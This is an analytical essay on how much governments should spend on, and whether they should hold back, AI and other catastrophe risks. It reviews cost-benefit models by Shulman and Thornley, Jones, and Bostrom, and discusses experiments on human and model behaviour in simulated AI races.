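"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, considers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley judge that a package of preventive measures costing the United States less than $400 billion over a decade would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, this reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average.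 At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

The weakest link is the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar and do not derive it from evidence on particular measures. For Americans now alive to break even, the true figure would have to be at least 0.077 points, so there is some room for error but not a great deal on these cautious assumptions. (With the values they consider more realistic, the benefits exceed the costs more than 20 times over.)

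Most of the money would go to pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the same calculation, that part would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by one chance in 65,000. But the $10 billion would fund research and better institutions. Shulman and Thornley class slowing down dangerous technologies separately, among measures that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures and other improvements. Their argument is therefore good support for spending on AI safety but much weaker support for restraint.

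Jones reaches a similar conclusion about spending with a simple formula. If *s* is the share of national income that a country should spend on reducing the risk, then

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%. In a fuller version of the model, his baseline assumptions justify spending 15.8% of GDP, and assuming a risk of 0.5% instead still justifies 8.3%. Some combinations of assumptions justify no spending, mainly when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

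He had earlier asked the question that matters more for restraint, which is whether to go on using a technology that brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, derives a rule for when to stop. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American today. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk, the left-hand side is 6% and society should continue. At a 2% risk it is 12%, and society should stop immediately. Jones chose both risks purely for illustration, which makes it all the more striking that doubling one of them reverses the answer.

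The value of a year of life also rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. It rises faster when the benefit of additional consumption declines faster. At a 1% annual risk of extinction, people for whom that benefit declines slowly should continue developing AI for 40 years, growing 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. People for whom it declines faster should stop after two to five years, at a total risk of 2% to 4%.

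The prospect of longer lives raises the acceptable risk from AI, since people do not tire of staying alive as they tire of buying things. In slides, Jones (2025) puts that risk at about 25%, even for cautious people, if AI would halve death rates. For someone who counts only their own survival, dying of cancer is as bad as being killed by AI.

### The benefits that delay denies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds his whole case on this comparison. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens the launch of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. If a successful launch would cure ageing and raise life expectancy from 40 more years to 1,400, then launching increases a person's expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

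1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Waiting can be better than either, because safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay without discounting | Best delay with 3% discounting |
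|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

(The yearly fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45% after one year.)

In the cooperation experiments, discounting the future made players less willing to hold back. In Bostrom's model it can have the opposite effect, because the largest reward is the centuries of extra life that follow a successful AI launch, and people who discount those years are less eager to gamble on them. If life after the launch would also be much better than life now, discounting can again favour an earlier launch.

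The delays in the table depend heavily on how many people would die while waiting. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, at which 22% of people now alive would die within ten years. Shulman and Thornley project 6.45% for Americans. Real death rates are low for most people today and rise as they age, so far fewer people would die during a short wait than Bostrom's model implies.

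As a rough rule, waiting another year is worthwhile if the resulting fall in risk, divided by the chance that a launch would succeed, exceeds the share of people who will die that year. With Bostrom's death rate, this rule gives a delay of nine years in the third row, close to his 9.4. With a more realistic death rate of 0.8% to 1% a year, the best delay in the first row becomes eight to ten years instead of eight months. This makes the case for haste much weaker, but Bostrom's general point still holds, because people still die during the wait and, on these assumptions, an indefinite delay is not justified.

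In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best course is to develop the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers can study the actual system. He counts only people now alive and leaves possible future generations to later work. Including them would greatly increase the loss from extinction and so strengthen the case for waiting. Häggström calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

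None of the games in the earlier table includes a harm like the one Bostrom describes. A player who gives €20 to the climate account loses €20 but does not leave a sick person without a cure. People who oppose restraint in AI may therefore care just as much about others as people who support it. The old and the ill have the most to lose from a delay, so a vote on restraint could also divide people by age.

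### An illustrative decision rule

A break-even rule for AI, similar to the earlier one for the tree condition, would be to hold back if

*q* × Δ × *V* × *d* × *a* ≥ *C*.

The symbols mean:

- *C*: the cost of restraint now, per person.
- Δ: the fall in the chance of catastrophe if everyone holds back.
- *q*: the chance that rivals do hold back.
- *V*: the value of a life.
- *d*: the weight given to a benefit that comes later.
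- *a*: the share of the lives saved that the decision maker cares about.

Suppose a year of restraint costs 2% of US national income, or about $1,700 a person, and would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points if rivals joined in. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction in risk is worth $10,000 a person before discounting. The table uses a discount rate of 3% a year. The 80% figure comes from Shulman and Thornley, and the 10% figure is a guess.

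| When the harm would strike | Whose lives count | Value of the cut today | Lowest *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | Everyone's | $7,440 | 23% |
| In 10 years | People alive now (80%) | $5,950 | 29% |
| In 50 years | Everyone's | $2,280 | 75% |
| In 50 years | People alive now (10%) | $230 | No *q* is high enough |

Concern for future people hardly affects whether a government would hold back when the harm is ten years away, but determines it when the harm is 50 years away. In the 50-year case, a government that cared only about its present citizens would refuse to hold back even if it trusted its rivals completely, much like a selfish player in the tree condition.

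Discounting at 7% would raise the minimum in the second row from 29% to 42%. Distrust can be as great an obstacle. Holding back alone could increase the risk, for example by handing the lead to a less careful rival, although the rule assumes it has no effect. If it increased the risk by 0.05 points, the same minimum would rise to 52%. Concern and confidence are multiplied here, as in Bayle and colleagues' model, so an agreement that binds only some developers may leave *q* too low for the others to join.

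The cost is just as uncertain. If a year's delay postponed a technology that would prevent nearly all deaths, *C* would have to include the deaths of the roughly 0.75% of people who die in a year. At $10 million a life, that is $75,000 a person, far more than the $10,000 benefit. If the technology would have prevented only one death in 50 that year, the extra cost is $1,500, and restraint could still be worthwhile. The speed at which AI would start saving lives matters about as much as the size of the risk, which is the subject of much of the disagreement between Bostrom and his critics.

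### Experiments on AI races

The evidence so far comes from games about climate and shared resources, but a few researchers have now built games about AI itself. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited more than 300 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each company chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company ahead at the end won 100 points.

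A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all the points earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group of participants. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of a setback.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

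The payoffs may be one reason. Two companies that always choose Safe in a nine-round race share the prize and earn 59 points each. A company that chooses Unsafe once against such a rival wins the whole prize unless it has a setback. When the maximum risk is 90%, its risk of a setback is only 10%, so it can expect about 99 points. When the maximum is 60%, it can expect about 103. A company that always chose Unsafe would expect only about 12 points at the higher maximum and 49 at the lower one. The maximum therefore matters a great deal to a company that always chooses Unsafe, but very little to one that takes just enough risk to stay ahead.

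The rival's last choice mattered more. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. Conditional cooperators would behave this way. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that this does not prove one choice caused the next, because both depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

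The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe rival, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test the patterns before anyone relies on them.

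*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had advanced language models play the same game and extended it to more than two companies. This experiment, too, varied the maximum risk. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for human players.

Neither game is close to the situation that worries supporters of restraint. The setback affects only the company that took the risk and won, so a reckless player cannot harm the rival, the public or future generations. Players also learn the outcome within the session. No known experiment on AI restraint varies when the benefits arrive or who receives them. The findings on delay and future generations therefore apply to AI only by analogy, and the success rates from the climate game are not forecasts of what AI companies or governments will do.
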